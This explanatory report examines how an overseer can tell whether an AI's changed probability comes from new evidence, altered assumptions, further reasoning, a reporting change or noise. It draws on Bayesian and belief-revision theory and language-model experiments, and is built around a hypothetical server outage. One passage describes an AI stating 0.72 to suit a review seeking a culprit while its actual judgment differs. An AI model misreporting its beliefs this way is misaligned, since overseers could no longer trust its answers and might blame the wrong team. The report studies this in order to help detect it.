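# Telling evidence-driven updates from model revisions when an AI changes its stated beliefs

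## What can lie behind a changed probability

An AI system that gives diagnoses, forecasts or advice often states a probability, and it may state a different one later in the same conversation. The change can be a sound response to new information. It can also come from altered assumptions, more reasoning about the same facts, a change in what the AI reports without a change in its working judgment, or chance. A reader sees only the two numbers. Telling the causes apart draws on the theory of rational belief change, which philosophers and statisticians developed with people in mind, and on recent experiments with language models.

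In a hypothetical case, a company's service goes down overnight, and an engineer asks an AI how likely it is that a faulty software update caused the outage. The AI answers 0.30. It then reads an error log from the servers, and the engineer changes the task from finding the cause to reviewing the team that releases software updates. When the engineer repeats the question, the AI answers 0.72.

Both numbers are stated beliefs, meaning probabilities or judgments an AI gives when asked, whatever lies behind them. The log is evidence about what went wrong overnight. The new assignment hardly is, since the servers failed for the same reason whoever is under review. The assignment changes the framing (how the engineer poses the question and what role the AI takes), not the facts. How much of the move from 0.30 to 0.72 does the log account for?

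### How far evidence moves a number

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. The hypothesis here is that a faulty software update caused the outage, and the prior is the credence in that hypothesis before the log arrives. The likelihood is the probability of finding such a log, assuming the hypothesis is true. The name misleads many newcomers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls it unfortunate terminology because the "likelihood" of a hypothesis is a probability of the evidence.

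Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to combine these quantities, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds after the evidence, called the posterior odds, are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A credence of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 3/7, and 0.72 means odds of 0.72/0.28, or 18/7, which is six times as high. So the log justifies the whole change only if a log like this one is six times as probable after a faulty software update as after some other failure.

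Suppose the company's incident history shows entries of this kind in 60% of the outages that software updates caused and in 10% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the move from 0.30 to 0.72 is exactly right. If the figures are 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3, the odds rise only from 3/7 to 9/7, and the answer should have been about 0.56. The change in percentage points is a poor guide to how strong the evidence must be, since a rise of the same 42 points from 0.50 to 0.92 would take a likelihood ratio of 11.5.

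The rule determines how to get from the prior and the likelihoods to the new credence, but not what the prior and the likelihoods should be. Philosophers call this step conditioning, which means moving to the probabilities one already held on the supposition that the evidence is true. Two engineers can both apply the rule correctly and still disagree about the outage because they disagree about how often software updates break things.

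### What "belief" means for a language model

The AI in the example is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. It usually picks one by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the program's weights, the billions of numbers used in this computation, and in ordinary use they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The context window, the text the program takes in, does change. It includes instructions, the user's messages, the log and the program's own earlier answers. Many language models also write a reasoning trace, text they produce while working towards an answer, which is added to the context window. At each step the program computes large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, which a researcher with access to the weights can read and alter.

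*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a set of weights from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context window. By this definition, 0.30 and 0.72 come from two instances of one program. If nobody has swapped in another version, the difference must come from the text or from the random draws. "Model" can refer to the program, but in statistics it means the hypotheses under consideration, their priors, and the likelihoods that link them to evidence. A model in this statistical sense can change from one message to the next while the weights stay the same.

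People disagree about whether an AI has beliefs at all, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, acknowledges. An overseer, meaning anyone who has to judge whether to rely on the AI's answers, doesn't need to settle that debate. Smolin and Wilder asked language models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They inferred one hidden number per case from some of the answers, then checked whether it predicted the others. For the most capable models, this number ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The answer to a single direct request for a probability had over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power in the best models, and much less in weak ones.

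A belief in this sense is a regularity in answers. If 0.72 is one of the AI's beliefs, the AI should also recommend rolling back the software update, accept suitable bets on the cause, and give about 0.28 to the opposite claim. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) similarly treat the probabilities they elicit in *BASIL* as "behavioral commitments", without assuming anything about internal states. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. They tested only one-off decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, so the regularity may be weaker in a long working session.

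A model can have beliefs in this sense without following Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable language models, tested after only their initial training on text, come closer to following it. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that without a reasoning step, language models still fail to update accurately, even where the right answer follows from a simple formula. The stronger models' answers were mostly coherent within one dialogue but often conflicted across separate dialogues. This is a reason to ask for both numbers in the same conversation where possible.

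### Five causes

Ideally, a probability changes because of new evidence. For example, the AI finds a log entry that is six times as probable after a faulty software update, and it moves to 0.72 with its assumptions unchanged. Even then, the wording of the evidence matters. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave language models the same sentence as something "you learned" or as something "someone said", and measured how far it moved their probability for a related claim. In 13 of 15 set-ups the hearsay version moved it less, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. That may be reasonable, since hearsay deserves less weight, though Jhang makes no claim about how much less. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user's opinion can also be evidence. If the engineer ordered a review of the release team because of something the engineer knows, the new assignment is also some evidence.

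A model revision changes the AI's assumptions instead. When asked to act as a reviewer of the release team, the AI treats software updates as a more common cause of outages than it did before, so it starts from a prior of 0.46 rather than 0.30. With that prior, a likelihood ratio of only 3 from the log is enough to raise the probability to 0.72. The AI could also have changed its likelihoods or thought of a new hypothesis. Some revisions are improvements, but they still need their own justification because the log does not provide one.

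The probability can also change because the AI reasons further about information it already had. For example, the AI may have had the log in its context window when it said 0.30, but only later worked out from the timestamps that the errors began two minutes after the software update went live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the classic case. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity entails an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory without any new observations. Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that standard Bayesian theory has trouble with such cases because it assumes a reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so has nothing to learn by thinking.

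A language model can reason its way to different probabilities from the same facts. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate stretches of reasoning about each case, then asked several times for a probability after each stretch. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which stretch came before. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence a language model expressed at the start of its reasoning with its confidence at the end, and found that reasoning tended to move the answer further in the direction it already leaned. A probability that rises after more reasoning may therefore reflect something the model worked out, or it may reflect only its initial leaning.

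In a reporting change, the AI says 0.72 to suit a review that seems to call for a culprit, but the repairs it recommends still make sense only if a software update is an unlikely cause. Guo and Cui (2026) use simulated data in *BeliefScope* to show how hard this can be to detect. They built two artificial respondents on which social pressure had the same total effect, 0.9 units. In one, 0.8 of it altered the judgment and 0.1 the expression, and in the other the proportions were reversed. Without a separate measurement of the judgment, they could recover the total effect but not the split. Reporting can also change without pressure. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of a single figure cut the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. If an engineer changes the answer format between the two questions, the new format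 may therefore account for part of the change in the AI's answer.

The last possible cause is noise. The model happened to produce 0.72 this time, and would produce 0.60 if given the same question and text again. The amount of noise varies enormously between models. Guo and Cui asked three small open-weight language models each question three times under identical conditions. For two of the models, the typical spread in the stated probability was zero. For the third, Llama3.1-8B, the median standard deviation was 11.55 points on a 100-point scale, and its three answers to a multiple-choice version agreed in fewer than half the cases. If answers vary that much and are independent, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 16 points. A 42-point change would then be unlikely to come from noise alone, but a 10-point change would mean very little.

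### Mixed causes

Several of these causes can contribute to one change, and in the outage they probably do. Suppose again that the log is worth a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the AI's probability from 0.30 to 0.56, and something else has to supply a further factor of 2. Factors add on a logarithmic scale, so the log accounts for about 61% of the change (log 3 divided by log 6), and the other 39% needs another explanation. This division is cleanest when the causes act separately. If the role of reviewer makes the AI read the log itself as more damning, evidence and revision interact, and the shares depend on which set of likelihoods is used as the baseline.

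Causes can also cancel each other out. Guo and Cui found that Llama3.1-8B's stated probabilities changed little on average in response to evidence, and traced this to sizeable movements in opposite directions in different scenarios. A probability can therefore stay at 0.30 because a log pushed it up and a change of framing pushed it back down.

An AI may also hold the same probability more firmly in one case than in another. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coins. Someone who starts with no view about a coin puts the chance of heads at 0.5 after seeing one head in two tosses, or twenty in forty. One more head raises that to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. The paper defines a belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth. For an ideal reasoner, 64 tosses have a weight of 64 whether they are presented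 as a full record or as a count of heads and tails. Across nine language models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the count. So an AI that reached 0.72 by reading a raw log may respond differently to the next clue than one that reached 0.72 by reading a summary of that log.

### Why the cause matters, and how to look for it

An overseer who mistakes a change in the AI's role or reporting for a response to evidence will trust the 0.72 too much, and may blame the release team for a failure that began elsewhere. If the AI responded soundly to the log but the overseer thinks it was easily swayed, the overseer will discard a good diagnosis and leave the faulty software update in place.

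It makes sense to begin with the cheapest tests:

1. Check the records of what entered the context window between the two answers.
2. Calculate how far conditioning on that material should have moved the number.
3. Look for statistical patterns across a long series of changes.
4. Vary the evidence and the framing separately and ask again.
5. Read the reasoning trace, and test whether the answer depends on it.
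6. Examine the activations, which requires access to the weights that customers of a commercial AI service seldom have.

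## What counts as an evidence-driven update

A change from 0.30 to 0.72 is an evidence-driven update if conditioning on the new information accounts for it. Conditioning combines two conditions, and an AI can meet one while failing the other. Write P_old for the AI's credences before it learns some evidence E, and P_new for its credences afterwards. The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". Conditioning then sets

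P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) for every claim A

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, points out that this equation holds exactly when the reasoner is certain of E and is also rigid. Certainty means that P_new(E) = 1. Rigidity means that learning E leaves every probability conditional on E where it was:

P_new(A | E) = P_old(A | E) for every claim A

If someone is certain of E, conditioning on E changes nothing, so P_new(A) equals P_new(A | E). By rigidity, P_new(A | E) equals P_old(A | E), so P_new(A) equals P_old(A | E).

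The outage shows why rigidity is plausible. Suppose the log is weaker evidence than in the earlier calculations, because entries like it turn up in 60% of the outages that faulty updates cause and in 30% of the rest. With a prior of 0.30, the AI's credences divide into four cells:

| | Log entry exists | No such entry |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Other cause | 0.21 | 0.49 |

When the AI learns that the entry exists, it sets the right-hand column to zero and rescales the remaining cells to sum to 1. The new credence in a faulty update is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.21), or about 0.46. The two remaining cells keep their old proportion of 18 to 21. An AI that is certain that the entry exists and answers 0.72 has changed that proportion to 18 to 7. But the entry exists in both cells, so its existence alone seems to give no reason to favour one over the other, and something else tripled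 the odds.

### Why the axioms don't settle it

The probability axioms do not require any of this, because they govern only the credences someone holds at one time. No credence may be negative, certainties get 1, and the credences of incompatible claims add up. An AI that gives 0.30 to a faulty update and 0.70 to other causes obeys the axioms, and it still obeys them if it later gives 0.72 and 0.28, whatever happened in between. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking, writing in 1967, with noticing that the standard defence of the axioms doesn't obviously extend to conditioning. That defence is that credences that break the axioms expose their owner to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person regards as fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Two sets of credences held on different days do not expose anyone in this simple way if each set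 obeys the axioms.

In the 1970s, David Lewis supplied an argument to bridge the gap. Suppose the AI announces that its credence that a faulty update caused the outage will be 0.72 if the log entry turns up, although its current credence conditional on the entry is 0.46. A bookmaker buys a ticket from the AI for $0.46 that pays $1 if a faulty update was the cause and is refunded if there is no entry. The bookmaker also bets $0.16 that there is no entry, which at the AI's own odds returns $0.26 if there is none. If the entry turns up, the bookmaker loses that bet but sells the ticket back for $0.72, for a $0.26 profit on the ticket. Either way, the bookmaker finishes about $0.10 ahead.

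Lewis's argument only works if the bookmaker knows the AI's policy in advance. It therefore shows that a *plan* for responding to evidence should follow conditioning, but gives much less support for conditioning by someone who had no plan. Most of the disagreement about rigidity is about this distinction.

### Evidence that is less than certain

Conditioning also assumes that it is clear what someone has learned, as Bjorndahl (2025) notes in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*. With real logs it is often unclear, because the server's clock may be wrong or the error code may have two meanings.

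Jeffrey gives the example of a recording of Shakespeare that is read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. A listener who starts at about 0.5 for each hears the voice and moves to 0.9 for Gielgud. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but the listener could not put them into a sentence and condition on it. For such cases Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, which takes the new credence in E as given and works out the rest:

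P_new(A) = P_new(E) × P_old(A | E) + P_new(not E) × P_old(A | not E)

Suppose the AI ends up 90% confident that the log entry is genuine. Its earlier credence in a faulty update was 0.46 conditional on a genuine entry and 0.12/0.61, or about 0.20, conditional on there being none. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.20, which is about 0.435 with unrounded inputs. If the AI were certain the entry was genuine, the result would be 0.46, so its slight doubt about the entry slightly lowers its credence in a faulty update. The rule still requires rigidity, which here means that both conditional credences stay the same when the AI's confidence in the entry changes.

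The result is a weighted average, so it must lie between 0.20 and 0.46 however much the AI trusts the log. An overseer who doesn't know how much the AI trusted it can still conclude that the log did not produce 0.72 by this route.

The 0.9 in Jeffrey's rule is the AI's final credence that the entry is genuine, after it has taken everything into account, not the strength of the new indication. If a technician's report is nine times as probable when the entry is genuine as when it isn't, the AI should move from 0.39 to 0.85 on the entry, not to 0.90, and to about 0.42 on the faulty update. The difference grows as reports accumulate. Likelihood ratios multiply, so the order of independent reports doesn't matter. Under Jeffrey's rule, the latest figure replaces the one before it. If one report sets the credence in the log to 0.9 and a second sets it to 0.7, the AI finishes at 0.7, but if the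 reports come in the reverse order, it finishes at 0.9.

An overseer can also make the rule fit any change by dividing the possibilities finely enough. If the inputs are the four cells of the table, every change in their probabilities satisfies the rule, because a cell has no subdivisions whose relative probabilities must stay fixed. Jeffrey says that using the finest division amounts to starting over from scratch. The overseer could also enter 0.72 for "a faulty update caused the outage" as the input and learn nothing. The rule is useful for diagnosis only if the input is something other than the conclusion and whoever chose it had not yet seen the answer.

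A language model has an advantage over the listener with the recording because its input is an exact text. The AI may doubt that the log is genuine, but an overseer can be nearly certain that these lines were in the context window. So one can often return to plain conditioning, with "the AI received this text" as the evidence. This gives the same 0.435 if the text makes a genuine entry 90% probable and bears on the cause only through that entry. The result would differ if the release team had supplied the log and had a motive to edit it.

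### "Revision" and "update" in logic

In 1985, the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change, now called AGM, that uses no probabilities. It represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. Eight postulates govern how a new sentence revises the set. Among other things, the result must be another such set, contain the new sentence, and be consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself. If the new sentence doesn't conflict with the old set, the reasoner adds it, draws the consequences and keeps every old belief.

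The harder cases are those in which new evidence conflicts with existing beliefs. Suppose the AI believes that the software update went live at 02:10, that an update cannot cause errors before it goes live, and that this update caused the first errors. A log then shows that the first errors occurred at 01:55. The AI must give up at least one of the three beliefs, but the postulates do not determine which. That depends on how firmly the AI holds each one, which AGM theorists represent as a ranking.

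AGM revision and conditioning agree when new evidence E is consistent with what someone is already certain of. Conditioning on E then adds E and its consequences to those certainties without removing any. The two methods differ when E had a probability of zero. Conditioning is then undefined because it requires dividing by zero, but AGM revision still produces a new set of beliefs.

Logicians use the word "update" differently. They call a change in belief a revision when it corrects beliefs about a fixed situation, and an update when the world itself has changed. Suppose one of two servers, A and B, answered a signal at midnight, and nobody knows which. If the AI learns that A was down at midnight, that is a revision, and it should conclude that B was running. If it learns that an engineer switched A off after midnight, that is an update, and it should conclude nothing about B, because the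 answer may have come from A.

This report uses "update" and "revision" differently from the logical literature, where "revision" covers much of what "update" means here. In this report, "revision" means a change in the AI's assumptions. Once every claim has a time attached, conditioning can handle both server cases, and both are evidence-driven updates.

### The background that conditioning leaves alone

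What does a model revision change, if not the evidence? The computer scientist Pei Wang (1993), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, offers a useful way to put it. A probability has explicit conditions, which are claims the system can reason about and learn to be true. It also has an implicit condition, the background of statistics, estimates and general principles from which somebody set the prior in the first place. In Wang's notation the current credence in A is

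P_C(A | K)

where K is everything the system has learned since it started and C is the background. Conditioning adds the log to K. C stays as it was.

In these terms, an evidence-driven update changes K while C stays fixed, and a model revision changes C. When the engineer asks the AI to review the release team and the AI starts to treat software updates as a more common cause of outages, the role has changed C without adding any information about last night to K.

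Wang lists three requirements that new information must meet before a system can condition on it. It must be a plain yes-or-no claim, the system must already have a probability for it, and that probability must be above zero. Background knowledge doesn't have to meet any of these requirements. Suppose the company discovers that it has been recording a third of its update-caused outages as hardware faults. If the AI's probabilities cover only the cause of this outage and the presence of the log entry, it has no probability for the discovery, so it cannot condition on it and has to form a new prior. The AI also has to form a new prior when it learns of a cause that nobody had thought of, which is a case of awareness growth.

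A Bayesian has a good answer to part of this. If the AI had also started with credences about the accuracy of the incident history, the discovery would have been ordinary evidence. This answer covers only the corrections that somebody foresaw. It also means that the same change can be an update relative to a detailed model and a revision relative to a simpler one, so whether a change counts as a model revision always depends on how the original model is specified.

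Wang adds that nobody can recover the background from the probability. The AI's 0.30 could summarise a thousand past outages or be little more than a guess. For this reason, Wang's reasoning system also stores a confidence that grows with the amount of evidence. After learning about doves and swans, it puts the share of birds that fly at 0.9, with a confidence of 0.447. Evidence about penguins gives a share of 0 with a confidence of 0.288, and combining the two gives 0.6 with a confidence of 0.548. A Bayesian can keep the same information in a probability distribution over the share, like the coin-tosser whose belief has a weight of 64 tosses, but the engineer can't get it from an AI that reports only "0.30".

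### Rational changes that break rigidity

Some philosophers, including Jeffrey, whose own updating rule requires rigidity, think it is a mistake to demand rigidity at all. Jeffrey regards conditioning and his own rule as correct when their conditions hold but unjustifiable otherwise, and he sees no general obligation to make those conditions hold. People often change their minds after evidence they cannot state, in ways they did not foresee. On this view, which Jeffrey came to call radical probabilism, no claim about the world ever has to become certain, and a single change from 0.30 to 0.72 is not irrational merely because conditioning doesn't produce it.

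Lewis's bookmaker can't exploit the AI here, because the AI has no known policy to exploit. Radical probabilists still accept some constraints, mostly on patterns of change. If the AI alternated forever between a credence of 0.30 as a troubleshooter and 0.72 as a reviewer, a bookmaker could repeatedly buy bets at 0.30 and sell them at 0.72. The AI's present credence should also equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. This is known as the martingale property, and it can be checked over a long series of changes.

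Radical probabilists also distinguish between ways of arriving at a new belief. Someone may trust whatever they will think after another day's reflection and still refuse a pill that rewrites their opinions at random. To test whether a new role is more like reflection or the pill, one can ask the AI, before its assignment changes, whether being told to review the release team would be a reason to think software updates are more often at fault. If it answers no and its belief shifts that way anyway, the change fails by the AI's own standard, and radical probabilism does little to justify it.

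Stephen Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) gives a different argument against rigidity. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and someone has bet on three heads, which has a probability of 1/8. The bettor then learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads, which had a probability of 3/4. Conditioning raises the chance of winning to 1/8 ÷ 3/4, or 1/6. That is right if the bettor read a sign saying that the two coins did not both land tails. In a second case, the bettor sees one of the two coins land heads, but can't tell whose it is, and a curtain hides the other. The hidden coin and Cleo's each have an even chance of heads, so the chance of winning is now 1/4. In both cases the bettor has learned that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. But in the second, the probability that both did, given that at least one did, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so rigidity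 has failed.

The usual reply is that the bettor learned more in the second case, namely that the coin on the left landed heads, and conditioning on that gives 1/4. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this reply but finds it too easy. A full description of how the news arrived would be "bafflingly complex", and nobody has prior credences about such descriptions.

When an AI reads a log, I think the usual reply is better, at least in part. An overseer can save the text and record who chose it. An engineer who searches forty logs and pastes in the one with an error provides weaker evidence than one who opens a single log at random and finds the same error, but "there is an error in this log" describes both cases. Yablo's point about missing priors still holds, and it is a reason to describe the evidence at a level where somebody can estimate likelihoods.

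Yablo's replacement for conditioning is still close to conditioning, since it has the form of Jeffrey's rule. It assigns probabilities to the various things the observation may have shown and averages the old credences conditional on each. Those conditional credences stay fixed, so rigidity holds for what the observation showed, even though it fails for the bare claim that at least one coin landed heads.

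Yablo's argument complicates testing an AI with reworded prompts. "Your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken" is logically equivalent to "your ankle is sprained". Yet in his example, hearing the longer sentence from a doctor properly raises the probability of a break from 0.5 to 0.75, because it suggests that the doctor may have seen one. So an AI that gives different answers to two logically equivalent descriptions of the log may be responding to more than framing, since the choice of words can be evidence about what the speaker knows.

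### Learning by thinking

Further reasoning about known evidence raises a different problem for the criterion. If the AI is already certain of the log, then P(log) = 1, and conditioning on the log again changes none of its credences. Yet noticing the two-minute gap in the timestamps should still make it more confident. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Einstein's calculation about Mercury is an example.

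Daniel Garber's solution, which Jeffrey develops, treats the result of the thinking as something one learns. The evidence is then the discovery that the hypothesis explains the log, not the log itself. This discovery supports the hypothesis when it would be more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose the AI thought beforehand that the timestamps would fit a faulty update with probability 0.8 if the update was to blame and 0.2 if it wasn't. Finding that they fit has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the AI's probability that the update was to blame from 0.30 to about 0.63.

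A theory does not always gain support by explaining a fact. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that implies the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. This would count against the theory, because a theory of acupuncture that implies such a thing probably implies everything and is inconsistent. An AI that can find a story connecting the software update to any set of timestamps deserves the same suspicion.

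It can also be unclear whether evidence is old. The log may call a component "svc-14" while another document in the context window calls it the payments gateway, and the AI may realise only later that these are the same thing. It is then unclear whether the AI has learned a new fact or understood an old one better. Williamson (2025), in *The Content of Legal Evidence*, argues that the boundary between old and new evidence depends on how finely one distinguishes between the things evidence can say. Cases like this, where someone doesn't know that two names refer to one thing, favour fine distinctions. Standard probability theory favours coarser ones, because it treats claims that are true in exactly the same circumstances as one claim.

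Garber's approach requires the AI to have already had a credence about what its reasoning would conclude, and often it won't have had one. Logical induction, an algorithm that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016, doesn't need such a credence. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. It finds each new set of prices by balancing all the traders' demands at once, so there may be no likelihood ratio, fixed before the reasoning began, to check the change against.

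In practice, it is better to keep further reasoning separate from evidence-driven updates, because a reasoning trace is not another observation of the servers. An overseer can check the reasoning directly by asking whether the timestamps really differ by two minutes, and whether the AI would have reported the calculation if they had differed by two days.

### What the criterion can still do

If the dissenters are right, an overseer cannot conclude from a failure of rigidity that the AI was unreasonable. The overseer can still calculate how much of the change needs explaining. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the log accounts for a doubling of the odds, but the odds rose sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, about 61% of the change has no support from the log as recorded. The rest might come from the way the log was selected, from a correct piece of arithmetic, or from a reconsidered prior that the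 AI can defend. The overseer can look for evidence of each, and if they find only the new assignment, they have good reason to discount the 0.72.

An AI can pass this test without using the evidence. In the earlier example, the reviewer's role raised the AI's prior from 0.30 to 0.46 before it had read anything. An AI that took on the role and ignored the log would therefore answer 0.46, the same value that conditioning on this log gives. To distinguish that AI from one that read the log properly, someone has to change the log and keep the role fixed.

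## What counts as a model revision

A model revision can add a hypothesis, replace a prior or alter the likelihoods. Each changes the AI's probabilities in a distinctive way, but an overseer usually has to ask for more than one probability to see the pattern.

### New hypotheses

Suppose the AI gave a credence of 0.30 to a faulty update and 0.70 to a hardware fault, and had considered no other cause. It then thinks of the possibility that someone attacked the servers, and gives this a credence of 0.40. The AI cannot use conditioning to work out how to change its earlier credences, because it had no credence in an attack.

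The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the old hypotheses should keep their relative probabilities. They called this rule reverse Bayesianism. Conditioning removes possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion, whereas their rule adds a possibility and scales down the rest in proportion. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it for any two incompatible hypotheses A and B that both had a positive probability:

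P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

In the outage case, an attack has a probability of 0.40, and the remaining 0.60 is divided between the two older explanations in the ratio 3 to 7. The faulty update therefore has a probability of 0.18 and the hardware fault 0.42.

An overseer who asked only about the faulty update would see its probability fall from 0.30 to 0.18 and might look for evidence against it. Its odds have roughly halved, as they would after a log that was twice as probable if the update was not to blame. Yet the AI has learned nothing that favours hardware over the update, and the odds of the update against hardware are still 3 to 7. The overseer can see this by asking for the probabilities of all the hypotheses each time. If every old probability has shrunk by the same factor (here 0.6) and a new hypothesis takes up the difference, awareness growth is the likely explanation.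 Under this rule a new hypothesis can only lower the probabilities of the old ones, so it could not by itself have raised the faulty update from 0.30 to 0.72.

The rule applies to hypotheses that make a specific claim, not to those that only deny another hypothesis. If "something other than a faulty update" counted as an old hypothesis, its ratio to the faulty update would have to stay at 7 to 3. The faulty update would then remain at 0.30, and the attack would take all its probability from hardware. This matters when an engineer asks a yes-or-no question, because "no" may mean "hardware" the first time and "hardware or an attack" the second.

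Awareness can also grow when a hypothesis splits. The AI might realise that a faulty update could mean either bad code or a bad configuration file. Philosophers call this "refinement", and they use "expansion" for adding a new hypothesis, such as an attack. Reverse Bayesianism treats both alike. After a refinement, the probabilities of the two parts should add up to the 0.30 previously assigned to a faulty update.

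### Why the ratios sometimes have to change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule is sound in simple cases but is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposedly working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes an affair less probable relative to an old alternative, that the two are just warm friends. A new hypothesis can therefore change the relative probabilities of old ones, much as evidence does. They suggest that the ratio between the old probabilities should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing the old hypotheses.

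*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) presents a different difficulty. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also assign 0.5 to the claim that the singer is a tenant. Then you realize there might be another tenant.

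If all the old ratios stay fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable. Since "a tenant" also includes the other tenant, the other tenant must then have a probability of zero. Applying the rule only to incompatible claims gives the same result. "The landlord" and "a tenant" are incompatible and together cover every case, so each stays at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" are also incompatible, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, and the other tenant again gets zero. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal and let "a tenant" rise. For instance, the landlord and Bob could get 0.4 each and the other tenant 0.2, which raises "a tenant" to 0.6.

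Mahtani's second case shows that protecting the narrow categories and letting the broad one grow doesn't always work. You give 0.5 to a fair coin landing heads and 0.5 to tails, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. The starting credences and the logical relations between the claims are the same as in the flat case, but now heads and tails should stay equal, and some of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge. No rule based only on the old credences and their logical relations can give the right answer in both cases.

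The outage example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the only hardware fault the AI had considered was a failed disk, and it now thinks of failed power supplies. If it reached 0.70 for hardware by counting disk failures in the incident history, power supplies are like the other tenant, and the probability of a hardware fault should rise while that of the faulty update falls. If it counted every hardware fault, power supplies are like Stonehenge, and the faulty update should stay at 0.30. The overseer can't tell from the probabilities which case applies, and has to find out where the 0.70 came from.

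Mahtani thinks the explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished, even though neither had considered that there might be one. An overseer can look for something similar in a language model by rerunning the original conversation and asking directly how likely an attack is. If the AI again gives 0.40, the hypothesis was hardly new to it, and the 0.30 was an answer to a narrower question.

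Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save the rule by splitting the process into two steps. The reasoner first matches the new set of claims to the old set, disturbing as little of the earlier reasoning as possible, and only then assigns probabilities. One could decide, for example, that the old thought about "a tenant" was really about Bob and that the old thought about "the lion" was really about tails. Keeping the probability ratios between matched claims constant then gives sensible answers in both of Mahtani's cases. However, the reasoner still has to choose how to match the claims, so most of the difficulty moves to the first step. Steele and Stefánsson reject another two-step proposal, in which awareness grows with all ratios intact and a separate learning event then changes them, because they see nothing that would prompt the second step.

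Others deny that conditioning needs a supplement. An orthodox Bayesian can include a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", from the beginning. Critics object that nobody has a basis for giving it a probability. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this objection fails and that all awareness growth is refinement, in which a reasoner learns to tell apart possibilities it previously lumped together. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a reasoner can make sense of "everything else" without already grasping the full range of possibilities, and they do not think rationality requires anyone to try.

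A catch-all is useful to an overseer whoever is right about the philosophy. If the AI had originally given 0.30 to a faulty update, 0.55 to hardware and 0.15 to anything else, merely thinking of an attack would only divide up the 0.15. If the AI then gave an attack 0.40, at least 0.25 would have to come from the other two explanations, and the overseer could ask the AI what justified the change.

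### Discovery mixed with evidence

New hypotheses usually come with new evidence. An AI may learn from a single line of a log both that a certain kind of hardware fault exists and that it did not occur. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) proposes a rule for such cases, called extended Bayesianism. The reasoner first extends its old probabilities to cover the new distinctions, without changing the probability of anything it could already describe, and then conditions on the evidence as usual.

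His example is a patient who assigns probability 1/2 to disease A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. The doctor explains that C has two variants and that the test results exclude the second. If the patient divides C equally, each variant gets 1/8. Removing the second leaves a total of 7/8, and rescaling gives 4/7 to A, 2/7 to B and 1/7 to the remaining variant of C. A is still twice as probable as B, but C is now less probable relative to both.

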